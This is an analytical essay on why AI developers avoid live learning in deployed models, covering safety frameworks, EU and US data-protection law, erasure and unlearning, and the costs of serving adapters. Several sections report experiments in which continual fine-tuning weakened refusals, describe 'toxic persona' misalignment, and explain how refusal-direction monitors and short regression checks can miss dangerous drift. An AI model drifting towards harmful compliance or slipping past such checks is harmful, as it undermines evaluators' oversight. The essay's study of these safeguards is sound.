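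OpenAI planned automated tests to keep up with models it updates without full retraining, according to The Decoder. The framework may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Since it was evidently willing to delay training for safety and say so publicly, its silence about live learning is slightly more informative.

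Google's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for an assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The 2026 version relies more on risk reports every three to six months. At Cursor's pace, a company could ship about 876 updates in six months.

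Rules based on increases in capability could miss the safety losses in the experiments above. The Llama model became more likely to help with harmful requests while its scores on the tasks it was trained on stayed high, and such an update might not count as a gain in dangerous capability.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before release. They must also update reports on the most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company applies the code.

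California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company that adopted live learning would therefore have considerable freedom to decide when hundreds of small updates added up to a substantial modification.

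The EU AI Act directly addresses systems that keep learning only in its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices. Under Article 15, developers must reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into its later training. Under Article 43, a high-risk system generally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

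The Act therefore permits live learning in high-risk systems if the developer can say beforehand how the system will change. That may be feasible for a medical scanner that recalibrates one measurement within fixed limits. It would be much harder for a general-purpose model, because the same 5,000 science questions affected the Llama model so differently depending on when it trained on them.

These rules can't explain why developers froze their models in the first place. ChatGPT's weights already stayed fixed during use when OpenAI launched it in 2022, before the company had published a preparedness framework and before either law had passed. But the rules may discourage developers from changing this now, because a company that adopted live learning would have to justify a new way of deciding when its old test results no longer applied.

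### Tests of four proposed remedies

A short regression suite is the easiest remedy to fit into a five-hour cycle. After each round of training, Guo and colleagues spent just under five minutes testing their models on 200 harmful prompts. If refusals had fallen by more than 5% from the original model's level, they trained the model briefly on safety examples. They did this three times in 15 rounds. Comparing each version with the original model rather than the previous one guards against slow drift.

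Such a test is good at finding common failures. But if a model does something dangerous in one answer out of 1,000, there is about an 82% chance that 200 prompts won't reveal it ($0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$). A quick check of refusals also can't replace the work of biologists who spend days testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Limits on drift would keep the model close to the version that evaluators tested. *In-Cell Learning* limits how far each weight can move. Released models often round each weight to one of 16 levels. The method stores new knowledge in the detail that rounding discards, so the developer can restore the released file exactly by rounding the updated weights.

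But the paper explicitly does not claim that the old tests remain valid for the updated model. Small changes to each weight can add up to an enormous change in behaviour. In one failed run, every weight stayed within its limits, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above two million, compared with roughly 10 to 30 for working versions.

Limiting changes in the model's outputs worked better. In another set of runs, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the 500 replay examples only to keep the model's outputs close to the original's, without training it on the model answers. After three tasks, Llama complied with 4.9% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% originally, and Mistral with 46.7%, compared with 52.1%. The method also preserved the original models' faults, including Mistral's high rate of compliance with harmful requests. That helps keep an evaluation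 valid, because the updated model behaved similarly to the tested one. Three updates and a few benchmarks are too little to show that the similarity would last through hundreds of updates.

A third proposal is to separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only adapters, their models still refused less often than before, so an ordinary adapter is not enough.

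Guo and colleagues separated directions of change instead. They first identified the changes to an adapter that most affect safe behaviour, and recorded them as the columns of a matrix $V$. During training, they removed most of the part of each gradient $g$ that lay in those directions. In its strict form, the calculation is

$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g.$$

What remains can teach the model about medicine or law while mostly avoiding the protected directions. Combined with a penalty for drift and the 200-prompt check, this kept the Llama 2 model's safety score at 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training. The model lost little usefulness, averaging 61.4 on the three subjects instead of 62.7. This is probably the most encouraging result of the group, although the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 85.2 in only three rounds.

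A developer could also put a safeguard outside the learning model, as Meta did with the classifier that checked BlenderBot 3's messages. Live learning can't change a frozen classifier, so evaluators' tests of it would remain valid for the kinds of reply they covered. But a model that trained on users' approval might drift towards harmful replies that the classifier didn't recognise.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes developers can monitor a model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. It compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine rebuilds itself. Checking the mechanisms might use few enough resources to be done after every update, and it might give a warning before the model's behaviour changes.

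OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona", which was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. They could sometimes use it to predict that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their tests of the model's answers showed any.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had less success with refusals. Earlier research had linked refusing to a direction in a model's internal activity. They measured this direction after training and compared it with the original model's, where a similarity of 1 would mean no change. After ordinary training, Mistral had a similarity of 0.737 and complied with about 70% of harmful requests. After training directly on refusals and good answers, without the limit on outputs, it had a similarity of 0.718 and complied with 1%. A monitor using only this number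 could not have distinguished the most dangerous version from the safest. It could have shown that both differed substantially from the model that evaluators tested, which would be a good reason to test them again.

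## Data-protection law

People tell chatbots about their health, employers and relatives. A company that trains a model on such conversations in the EU must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. Developers already retrain models on consumers' chats, so the law evidently allows this under some conditions. If those conditions are much harder to meet when weights change within hours, the law could still explain why developers avoid live learning.

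### Duties when training on chats

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. For training on chats, the most likely are consent and "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if it meets three conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how these apply to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as developing a chatbot. It must need the data, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. The rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

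The second step is difficult for live learning to meet. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, a file of notes adapted a model to a single user about as quickly as training separate weights did. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company has to train the weights on chats at all, or why it has to do so today rather than next month.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Training a model for everybody is a different purpose from answering one person's question about a rash, so the company has to tell her beforehand or show that the two purposes are compatible. For models that adapt to their users, the European Data Protection Board suggests asking whether people knew they were supplying data for the adaptation, and whether it changes only their own service or everyone's. On both questions, memory features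 and personal adapters fare better than updates to weights that all users share.

Companies must also take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. Live learning could help, since a model that gives the wrong birth date for someone might be corrected the same day, but it might also pick up a false rumour about that person just as quickly from another user's chat.

Two rights matter most after the data has been collected. If a company relies on legitimate interest to use people's data, they can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. People can also have their data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent or successfully object. The company normally has a month to respond to such requests. A company that updated its model on Cursor's five-hour schedule would ship 144 updates in 30 days.

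Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and political opinions. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data that it can't separate at the time of collection, a single sensitive item can make processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. Chat logs are this kind of mixture. A company could run an automatic filter within five hours, but people would have little time to check what it had missed.

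### When a model contains personal data

According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data cannot be assumed to be anonymous just because its weights are numbers, since information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in them. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that anyone, using any means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it or obtain such data by querying it. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

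If a model is anonymous, running it doesn't involve personal data from its training, and a request for erasure covers only the stored chats. Otherwise, the GDPR also applies to the weights. Like a safety evaluation, evidence of anonymity goes out of date when the model changes. A test showing that nobody could extract personal data from Monday's checkpoint doesn't establish the same for Tuesday's. A company using live learning would have to keep repeating the tests or show that its training method reliably prevents memorisation.

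Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce information about particular people. The EDPB gives the example of a model trained on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it. An adapter trained to reflect one user's habits and attached to her account probably couldn't be anonymous either.

The opinion also lists safeguards that can tip the balance in a company's favour. One is to wait a "reasonable period of time" between collecting training data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. Another is to offer an unconditional opt-out before any training begins. The opt-out is compatible with live learning, but a wait of weeks would turn live learning into periodic retraining. The opinion gives the waiting period as an example, not a requirement. It is addressed to regulators, who must take it into account when judging a company's practice.

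### Why a lesson is harder to erase than a note

A developer can delete a stored note without affecting anything else, but a lesson stored in a model's weights shares those weights with other lessons. Even if the developer had recorded exactly how one lesson changed each weight, subtracting that change later would usually give the wrong result.

A model with a single weight shows why. The weight starts at 0, and each lesson moves it halfway towards a target $y$:

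$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.5\,(y - w).$$

The first lesson has a target of 4 and moves the weight from 0 to 2. The second has a target of 2, so the weight stays where it is. If the developer now subtracts the first lesson's change, the weight falls from 2 to 0. But a model that had never received the first lesson would have moved from 0 to 1 during the second. The second lesson had no effect only because the first had already moved the weight to 2. To remove the first lesson exactly, the developer has to return to the starting weight and train again without it.

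This matters in practice because models sometimes keep recognisable traces of individual examples. Carlini and colleagues tested for such traces in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), which the EDPB cites. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, generate 600,000 passages, and used statistical tests to select 1,800 that looked memorised. Of these, 604 contained memorised training text, and 16 included private individuals' contact details.

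GPT-2 is an old model that OpenAI trained on web pages rather than chats. It could reproduce some text that came from only one document, but repetition helped. In the strongest example, an 87-character string had appeared ten times in that document. A remark that a user typed once would probably be harder to extract. The risk would be greater for an adapter trained intensively on a few conversations, as a personal adapter might have to be.

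"Unlearning" methods try to remove information without retraining the whole model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied several of these methods to facts that models had learned in pre-training. They then trained the models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others, which the models couldn't have worked out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Most of the information had apparently remained in the weights but become harder for the models to use.

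Deeb and Roger designed the retraining as an attack, but a model that learns from its users might undergo something similar by accident. If a company suppressed one employee's details and the model then trained on chats about her colleagues, the details might come back without anyone trying to extract them. A test run on the day of deletion wouldn't reveal the problem.

### One deletion request

Suppose the Madrid programmer is planning a release with her coding assistant and mentions that she will be away in June for surgery. Ten days later she asks the company to erase the remark.

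With a memory feature, the company can erase a user's remark by deleting the chat and any note made from it, which may be stored separately. The remark is then absent from the model's context from the next session on. Backups may hold copies for a while, but staff can search them or let them expire, and can check that the text is gone.

With a pooled model updated daily, the company can delete the chat just as quickly, which keeps it out of later training. But the remark may have influenced the weights on the first night, and nine more updates have since built on them. The company could argue that the model doesn't contain the remark in any recoverable form. That is quite likely true of one sentence among millions, but the company would need evidence. It could also filter the model's replies, which would hide the remark without removing it.

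The exact remedy is to restore the checkpoint from ten days ago and repeat all ten rounds of training without her chat. A company might do this once, but if it had ten million users and one in 100,000 made such a request each day, it would receive 100 requests a day and would always be retraining. It could process the requests in monthly batches, but users would keep getting replies from the affected weights until then.

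Old checkpoints may also contain information that the company has since removed from the current model. A rollback for safety reasons could therefore restore data the company had promised to erase. To prevent this, the company would have to delete the affected checkpoints or repeat the removal after every rollback.

A personal adapter is much easier to handle, because the company can delete it along with the chat. The programmer then loses everything else the adapter had learned, unless the company has kept her other chats and can train a replacement on them. A personal adapter still gives her more dependable erasure than any other way of learning in the weights.

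### Penalties and orders to delete models

South Korea's penalty over the chatbot Iruda shows that a regulator can object to the source of training data. Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, launched Iruda in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student and suspended it within a month. The company had built it with about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from roughly 600,000 users of its other apps, including one that analysed people's relationships from their chats.

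In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties totalling 103.3 million won (about $93,000) on Scatter Lab. The company's privacy policy had mentioned developing new services, but the commission found that this mention didn't give it valid consent to build a chatbot, because users couldn't reasonably have expected that use. The company had also failed to remove or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training.

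Scatter Lab had collected the messages used for Iruda earlier and for other products, so this was not a case of live learning. Iruda's replies came from a database of about 100 million sentences, so a real person's words could reappear without anyone extracting them from the model's weights. The legal problem was purpose limitation, which would apply equally to periodic retraining.

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had kept users' photos after they deactivated their accounts. The FTC ordered the company to delete those photos and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay a $1.5 million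 penalty over a children's weight-loss app and to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected illegally.

According to the EDPB, European regulators may also order a company to erase part of a dataset, all of it, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. Losing a frontier model would cost a large developer far more than most fines. With live learning, a month of training after the first use of unlawfully used chats could leave every checkpoint from that month affected. However, the company could return to the last unaffected checkpoint and lose only a month's learning, whereas a company that had trained a periodic release on the same chats might lose a much larger training run.

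Italy's case against OpenAI came closest to testing whether a company may train on chats. The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, began investigating after a bug in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It temporarily banned the service, then allowed it back after OpenAI promised, among other things, to make its opt-out form for user content more visible, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that the company hadn't shown it had identified a legal basis before it began using personal data to train ChatGPT's models.

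OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court held that Italy had lost its authority over the case in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its only establishment in the European Economic Area. The Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The court didn't examine OpenAI's nine other arguments, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

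The annulment left no fine in force in Europe over ChatGPT's launch. Regulators have had more success with informal pressure and urgent court applications, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In June 2024, Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. The Irish regulator also took X to court over its use of EU users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These cases show that data-protection law can delay or prevent training, but none concerned how quickly a company updates its weights.

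### The digital omnibus

The EU may soon make the legal basis for AI training clearer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The member states at first resisted, and a draft from April 2026 explicitly opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that includes a version of the article, numbered 88bis.

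The new article's practical effect is disputed. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies already rely on legitimate interest, and the article would settle whether they may. On Cornelißen's reading, they would still have to weigh their interest against users' rights, and people could still object. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against the change, thinks this weighing would almost automatically favor companies. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the listed safeguards add nothing to existing law and that companies could use decades-old chats without asking anyone.

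The Council's text also makes an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties. The exception allows for the difficulty of removing data from a model's weights, and it would make a pooled model that learns live easier to defend. But it covers only data included by accident, and people often tell chatbots about their illnesses on purpose.

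None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Negotiations will follow. On 19 November, a coalition including the French human-rights league LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, LDH, 2026).

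In their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), industry groups wrote in September that a clear legal basis for AI training "remains the priority". Legal uncertainty evidently matters to them, but they need a clear legal basis for ordinary training too, so the letter is weak evidence that the law is holding back live learning in particular.

### Consumer terms and business contracts

Consumer terms usually let people opt out of future training but don't promise to remove what a model has already learned. Anthropic, which had generally not trained on consumers' chats, adopted this arrangement in August 2025. Users had to choose whether to allow training, and the switch in the notice was on by default. Anthropic would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed, compared with 30 days if they refused.

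Anthropic explained the longer, five-year retention period partly by its development schedule, since models released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. Leading developers have rarely linked their treatment of chats to the pace of their training in public, and Anthropic was describing periodic retraining. A company that trained on each chat within hours and then discarded it wouldn't need to keep it for five years for that purpose.

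Users can withdraw permission to train on their chats, but only for future training. Anthropic said that if a user turned the setting off, it would leave her stored chats out of later training, though they might remain in training runs already under way and in finished models. This right can still be valuable when models are retrained periodically. If the next run starts in three months, a user who changes her mind after a week can keep her chats out of the weights entirely. If the model were updated every five hours, it would already have been updated about 33 times by then, possibly on her chats.

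Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms exclude training by default, and the GDPR gives providers a reason to treat businesses differently from consumers. When a provider handles personal data on a business's behalf, it may use the data only as the business instructs. If it trains its own general model on the data, it takes on responsibility for that use and needs its own legal basis. Businesses also have trade secrets to protect, whether or not the data is personal.

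Under such contracts, a developer can't train on the corrections that a bank's programmers give its coding assistant. But the bank could instruct the developer to train an adapter for the bank's use alone, much as Google's customers can already do with Gemini. The contracts help explain why developers don't pool business users' corrections, but not why they don't offer each customer a model that learns from its own staff.

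### Whether the law explains the restraint

Live learning gives a company less time to filter chats, and gives users less time to object before training makes erasure difficult. A cautious lawyer at a company with hundreds of millions of European users could reasonably advise against it, especially for pooled weights. The lawyer could accept periodic retraining because it allows months for filtering and objections. The law therefore probably adds to the case for restraint, but three facts suggest that it isn't the main reason developers have held back.

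OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 with frozen weights. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for its training by then. If that is right, OpenAI was paying little attention to the GDPR and is unlikely to have frozen the weights to comply with it.

Companies can also adapt a practice to local law. Meta's pause applied to people in Europe, and a developer could limit live learning to US consumers who had agreed to it. Some legal risk would remain, since some states have privacy laws and users' chats mention other people who haven't agreed. But no general-purpose developer appears to have launched even this limited version, whereas Cursor introduced live learning in a product that lets users opt out of training through a privacy setting.

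Data-protection law is probably not the main obstacle. If it were, companies would probably have started with personal adapters, which learn from a single user's conversations and are the easiest to erase. But these adapters are hardly more common in the large developers' products than pooled models that learn live. The law does little to explain that, and the cost of running a separate set of weights for every user may explain it better.

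## The cost of serving separate weights to each user

A chatbot is affordable partly because all its users share one copy of the weights. Giving each user a full copy would lose that saving, but adapters avoid most of the loss. Cost is therefore a weaker explanation for developers' restraint if each user would have only a small part of the model to themselves.

### Batching

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Reading the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows, so the chips can use each read to do the same arithmetic for several users, which engineers call batching.

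The Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes. A group of chips that reads 14 terabytes a second could read all the weights in a hundredth of a second, and so generate 100 tokens a second for one user. If 100 users share the same weights, each reading produces a token for every user, or 10,000 tokens a second in total. If each user has a separate full copy, the chips must read 14 terabytes to give everyone one token, which takes a second. Total output falls to 100 tokens a second, and the copies fill 100 times as much fast memory.

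This leaves out the memory each user's context needs, but the batch size is realistic. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips generating replies need tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of their memory.

### Storage and training

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, so a million personal copies would take up 1 exabyte. An adapter with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, so a million of them would take up 2 petabytes, one five-hundredth as much. If disk storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, each full copy costs $20 a month and each adapter costs four cents.

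Researchers often use much smaller adapters. The one in *SPRInG* (2026) takes 6.2 megabytes, and *User as Engram* (2026) puts a million users' adapters at 14.2 terabytes, or about 14 megabytes each. Those adapters were for small models, but disk space is not a serious obstacle even at 2 gigabytes per user.

Training costs more than storage. Reading a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses for that token, while training on it takes about six. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* derives this threefold ratio for an $N \times N$ matrix. Computing the output takes $N^2$ multiply-and-add steps. Training needs another $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers and $N^2$ more to work out how to change the matrix, for a total of $3N^2$.

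With an adapter, the large matrix stays fixed, so the developer can skip the last of these steps and do a little extra work on the two thin matrices instead. If $r$ is the adapter's rank, the narrow dimension of those matrices, the total is

$$2N^2 + 6Nr.$$

For $N = 8{,}192$ and $r = 64$, this comes to about $2.05N^2$, or 68% of the compute needed for full training. That is roughly four operations per active weight.

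Suppose a user exchanges a million tokens with a model in a month, and the developer trains her adapter once on all of them. The computation for that user triples, from about two million operations per active weight to six million. The developer's cost should rise by less than that, because training can process many tokens in parallel and so uses the chips more efficiently than writing a reply does. The extra computation would still be a lot to provide to a customer who pays a flat monthly fee.

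### Many adapters on one model

An adapter preserves most of the benefit of batching because a layer's output is $W_0x + BAx$. The first term takes most of the computation and uses the same weights for every user, so the chips can compute it for all users together. Only the second term uses weights specific to each user.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a system on this principle that kept all the adapters in a computer's ordinary memory and copied to the chip only those that current requests needed. It could serve thousands of adapters from a single chip. Merging each adapter into the model would have removed the extra calculation, but it would have created a full copy of the model for each adapter and prevented the system from batching requests for different adapters. *Punica* (2023) describes a similar system, which groups requests for different adapters into one calculation.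 Standard serving software now includes this technique.

Storing thousands of adapters is much easier than using hundreds at once. Chen and colleagues list the memory that a rank-64 adapter needs on several models. The last column below multiplies their figures by 100, for a batch of 100 users who each have a personal adapter.

| Model | Model's own weights | One adapter | 100 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
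| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 21 GB |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 105 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 169 GB |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 618 GB |

Adapters for the last two models are large because those models use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. But an adapter needs a separate pair of thin matrices for every expert, and this Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer. The design has become more common in large models, so adapters now save less memory than they did when Sheng and colleagues built S-LoRA.

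Users wait longer for replies when the adapters don't all fit in the chips' memory. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight chips and aimed to start nearly all replies within a quarter of a second. When only a small share of the adapters fit, the slowest 5% of requests took hundreds of seconds to start. The chips were also underused, since a request can't join a batch until its adapter has loaded. Some adapters in the test were much more popular than others, which helps because one loaded adapter can serve several requests, but a personal adapter would only serve requests from one person.

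Engineers are reducing these costs. InfiniLoRA, which moves the adapters to separate machines, handled about three times as many requests within its time limits as earlier systems. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops each adapter partway through a reply and lets the original model finish. This served up to 3.02 times as many requests, but reduced relative accuracy by an average of 2.9%. Such a large gain from so crude a method suggests that adapters still slow a busy service considerably.

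A developer can also make each user's part smaller. The Qwen3 adapter would shrink from 6.18 gigabytes to about 0.1 gigabytes at rank 1. Other methods put most of the learning into weights that all users share and keep only a small part separate for each user. *User as Engram* reduces that part to 88 kilobytes. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) finds that its shared method needs a total of 151 megabytes for 1,024 users, compared with 22.5 gigabytes for the largest alternative. How small the personal part can be depends on what it has to learn.

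### What an adapter can learn

A personal adapter has enough raw capacity for one user. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Tan, Du and Feng trained adapters on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them, and found that the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. A typical personal adapter in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) has about 4.2 million weights, so at 2 bits each it would hold 8.4 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising ordinary text takes about one bit per token, so this adapter could in principle hold about eight million tokens, probably more than most people type to a chatbot in years.

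Adapters recall much less than this in practice. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on lists of invented names and phone numbers. Accuracy fell as the lists grew from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and low-rank adapters failed first. With 64,000 tokens, splitting the list among several small adapters worked better than using one large adapter, but only if the system always picked the right one. On questions about research papers, a standard search method picked the wrong adapter so often that a single adapter could do better.

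The form of the training text also mattered. An adapter for a Llama model scored 3.2 on questions about a paper after training on the paper's own text, and 6.8 after training on a mixture that added summaries, rewrites, and questions with answers. The mixture was about four times as long, and another model had to write the additions. A developer that did this for every user would pay for both the writing and the extra training. Back and colleagues conclude that an adapter is rarely enough on its own and works best alongside stored text that the model can look up.

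Ratings are even less suitable for teaching facts. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers to some training examples. Adapters trained to imitate the answers stored 92% of the secret information, while those trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a secret and so never received a reward for one. If the Madrid programmer only clicks thumbs-down, her adapter may learn to avoid the removed library function, but it can't learn the replacement's name unless the model happens to write it. Reinforcement learning can still change behaviour with very small adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters learned to solve mathematics problems as well as full training did.

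Programmers most want a model trained on their company's own code, but Goedecke doubts that this training teaches the model how the code works. He guesses that each example may be too small to make a difference, that adapters may not change the model deeply enough, or that the code may have to be introduced at an earlier stage of training.

Published experiments only partly support Goedecke's view. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) reports that models trained on one organisation's code became better at completing it and matched untuned models about ten times larger. *Code2LoRA* (2026) uses a second network to generate an adapter directly from a project's code, and can revise the adapter after each change to that code. On projects that were still changing, these adapters completed 60.3% of test lines exactly, 5.2 percentage points more than a single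 adapter shared by all projects.

The two views are compatible. Completing a line mostly requires familiarity with a project's names and conventions, while fixing a fault across ten files requires understanding how the parts work together. An adapter might well learn to write comments in Spanish without learning why the payment service retries a failed transaction. Code2LoRA's gain over a shared adapter is also modest, so it gives a company little reason to run thousands of separate adapters.

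### Upgrades

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, so if the developer replaces those weights, it can make the new model worse. Suppose a weight in the old model is 3, and a user's adapter has learned to subtract 1 because 2 works better for her. If that weight is already 2 in the new model, the adapter will lower it to 1. If the new model's matrices are a different size, the adapter can't be applied.

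Apple has had this problem with the small model that runs on its phones and computers. Software companies could train adapters of about 160 megabytes for it, but Apple told them in *Foundation Models adapter training* to train a new one for each version of the model. In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum for tools to do this for the next operating system. Apple replied in *Adapter Training Toolkit* that it is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", and gave no reason there.

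OpenAI is also closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI scheduled several fine-tuned models for shutdown on 23 October, including those based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and recommended ordinary models as replacements.

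Customers who have fine-tuned a model don't always want to move to a newer one. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) said that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft agreed to let them keep training these models, which were by then well behind the newest. With personal adapters, a developer could face the same request from millions of people.

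The alternative is for the developer to keep each user's data and train a new adapter on it for every new model. When GitHub offered businesses fine-tuned versions of its Copilot assistant in 2024, it planned to start from its newest model whenever it retrained a customer's version.

The computation needed to do this for everyone grows with the number of users. A million people with a million tokens each have a trillion tokens in total. If the new model's pre-training used 30 trillion tokens, and training an adapter takes two thirds as much computation per token, one pass over everybody's data would add about 2% to the pre-training computation. For 100 million people, it would take more than twice as much computation as the pre-training.

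### Testing and support

Each adapter makes a slightly different model that someone has to test. GitHub compared every customer's model with the standard one before deploying it, and Apple told companies to evaluate each adapter for both quality and safety. This testing is manageable for a few hundred business customers.

Testing adapters is much harder when a million people each have one that changes every day. Running Guo and colleagues' five-minute refusal check a million times would take a single machine more than nine years, so a developer would need about 3,500 machines to finish the checks daily. If each of the check's 200 prompts and its reply used 500 tokens in total, one run would use 100,000 tokens. Someone who exchanges a million tokens a month averages about 33,000 a day, so testing her adapter daily would take about three times as many tokens as she uses.

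A developer could test only a sample of adapters, or test each one monthly. But ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals, and a sample would miss any adapters outside it in which that had happened. Support also becomes more expensive, because staff can't reproduce a strange answer on the standard model when a user complains about it. They have to load that user's adapter, perhaps in an earlier version.

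### The cost of a memory feature

Notes about a user take up very little disk space. SPRInG stores both an adapter and a collection of past text for each user, and the text takes up about 0.3 megabytes, a twentieth of the adapter's size. The developer also doesn't have to train anything to use notes, and the next model can use the same ones.

A model that keeps notes has to reread them in each session. The index file that Claude Code loads can be 25 kilobytes long, or roughly 6,000 tokens. Reading it in 100 sessions a month would take about 1.2 million operations per active weight, while training an adapter on a million tokens would take four million. Notes take less compute in this example, though they could take more for a heavy user with long notes.

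Text in the context also takes up the chips' fast memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token. By Chen and colleagues' figures, 6,000 tokens would take about 0.9 gigabytes on the smaller Llama 3 model, more than four times as much as an adapter of rank 64. On the Qwen3 model they would take about 0.5 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the adapter's size. Notes therefore have the clearest advantage over adapters on mixture-of-experts models. GitHub said it tried adapters because looking up stored text was too slow for suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

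OpenAI told customers in an email that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service because "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). This is the most direct statement about cost from a leading developer, but it concerns training that customers set up themselves, on examples they have chosen, and doesn't mention live learning. Still, if businesses no longer find it worthwhile to train a model on carefully prepared examples, it would be harder to sell them one that trains automatically on whatever their staff type.

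### Which kinds of live learning cost can explain

Cost is enough to explain why nobody gives each user a full copy of a frontier model. That explanation hardly applies to pooled live learning, in which all users share one set of weights and the developer can batch their requests as usual. Cursor ran Composer this way. The developer still has to pay for training, but it can choose the most useful conversations to train on, and what the model learns is available to all users. A company that can afford to pre-train a frontier model could also afford some of this training.

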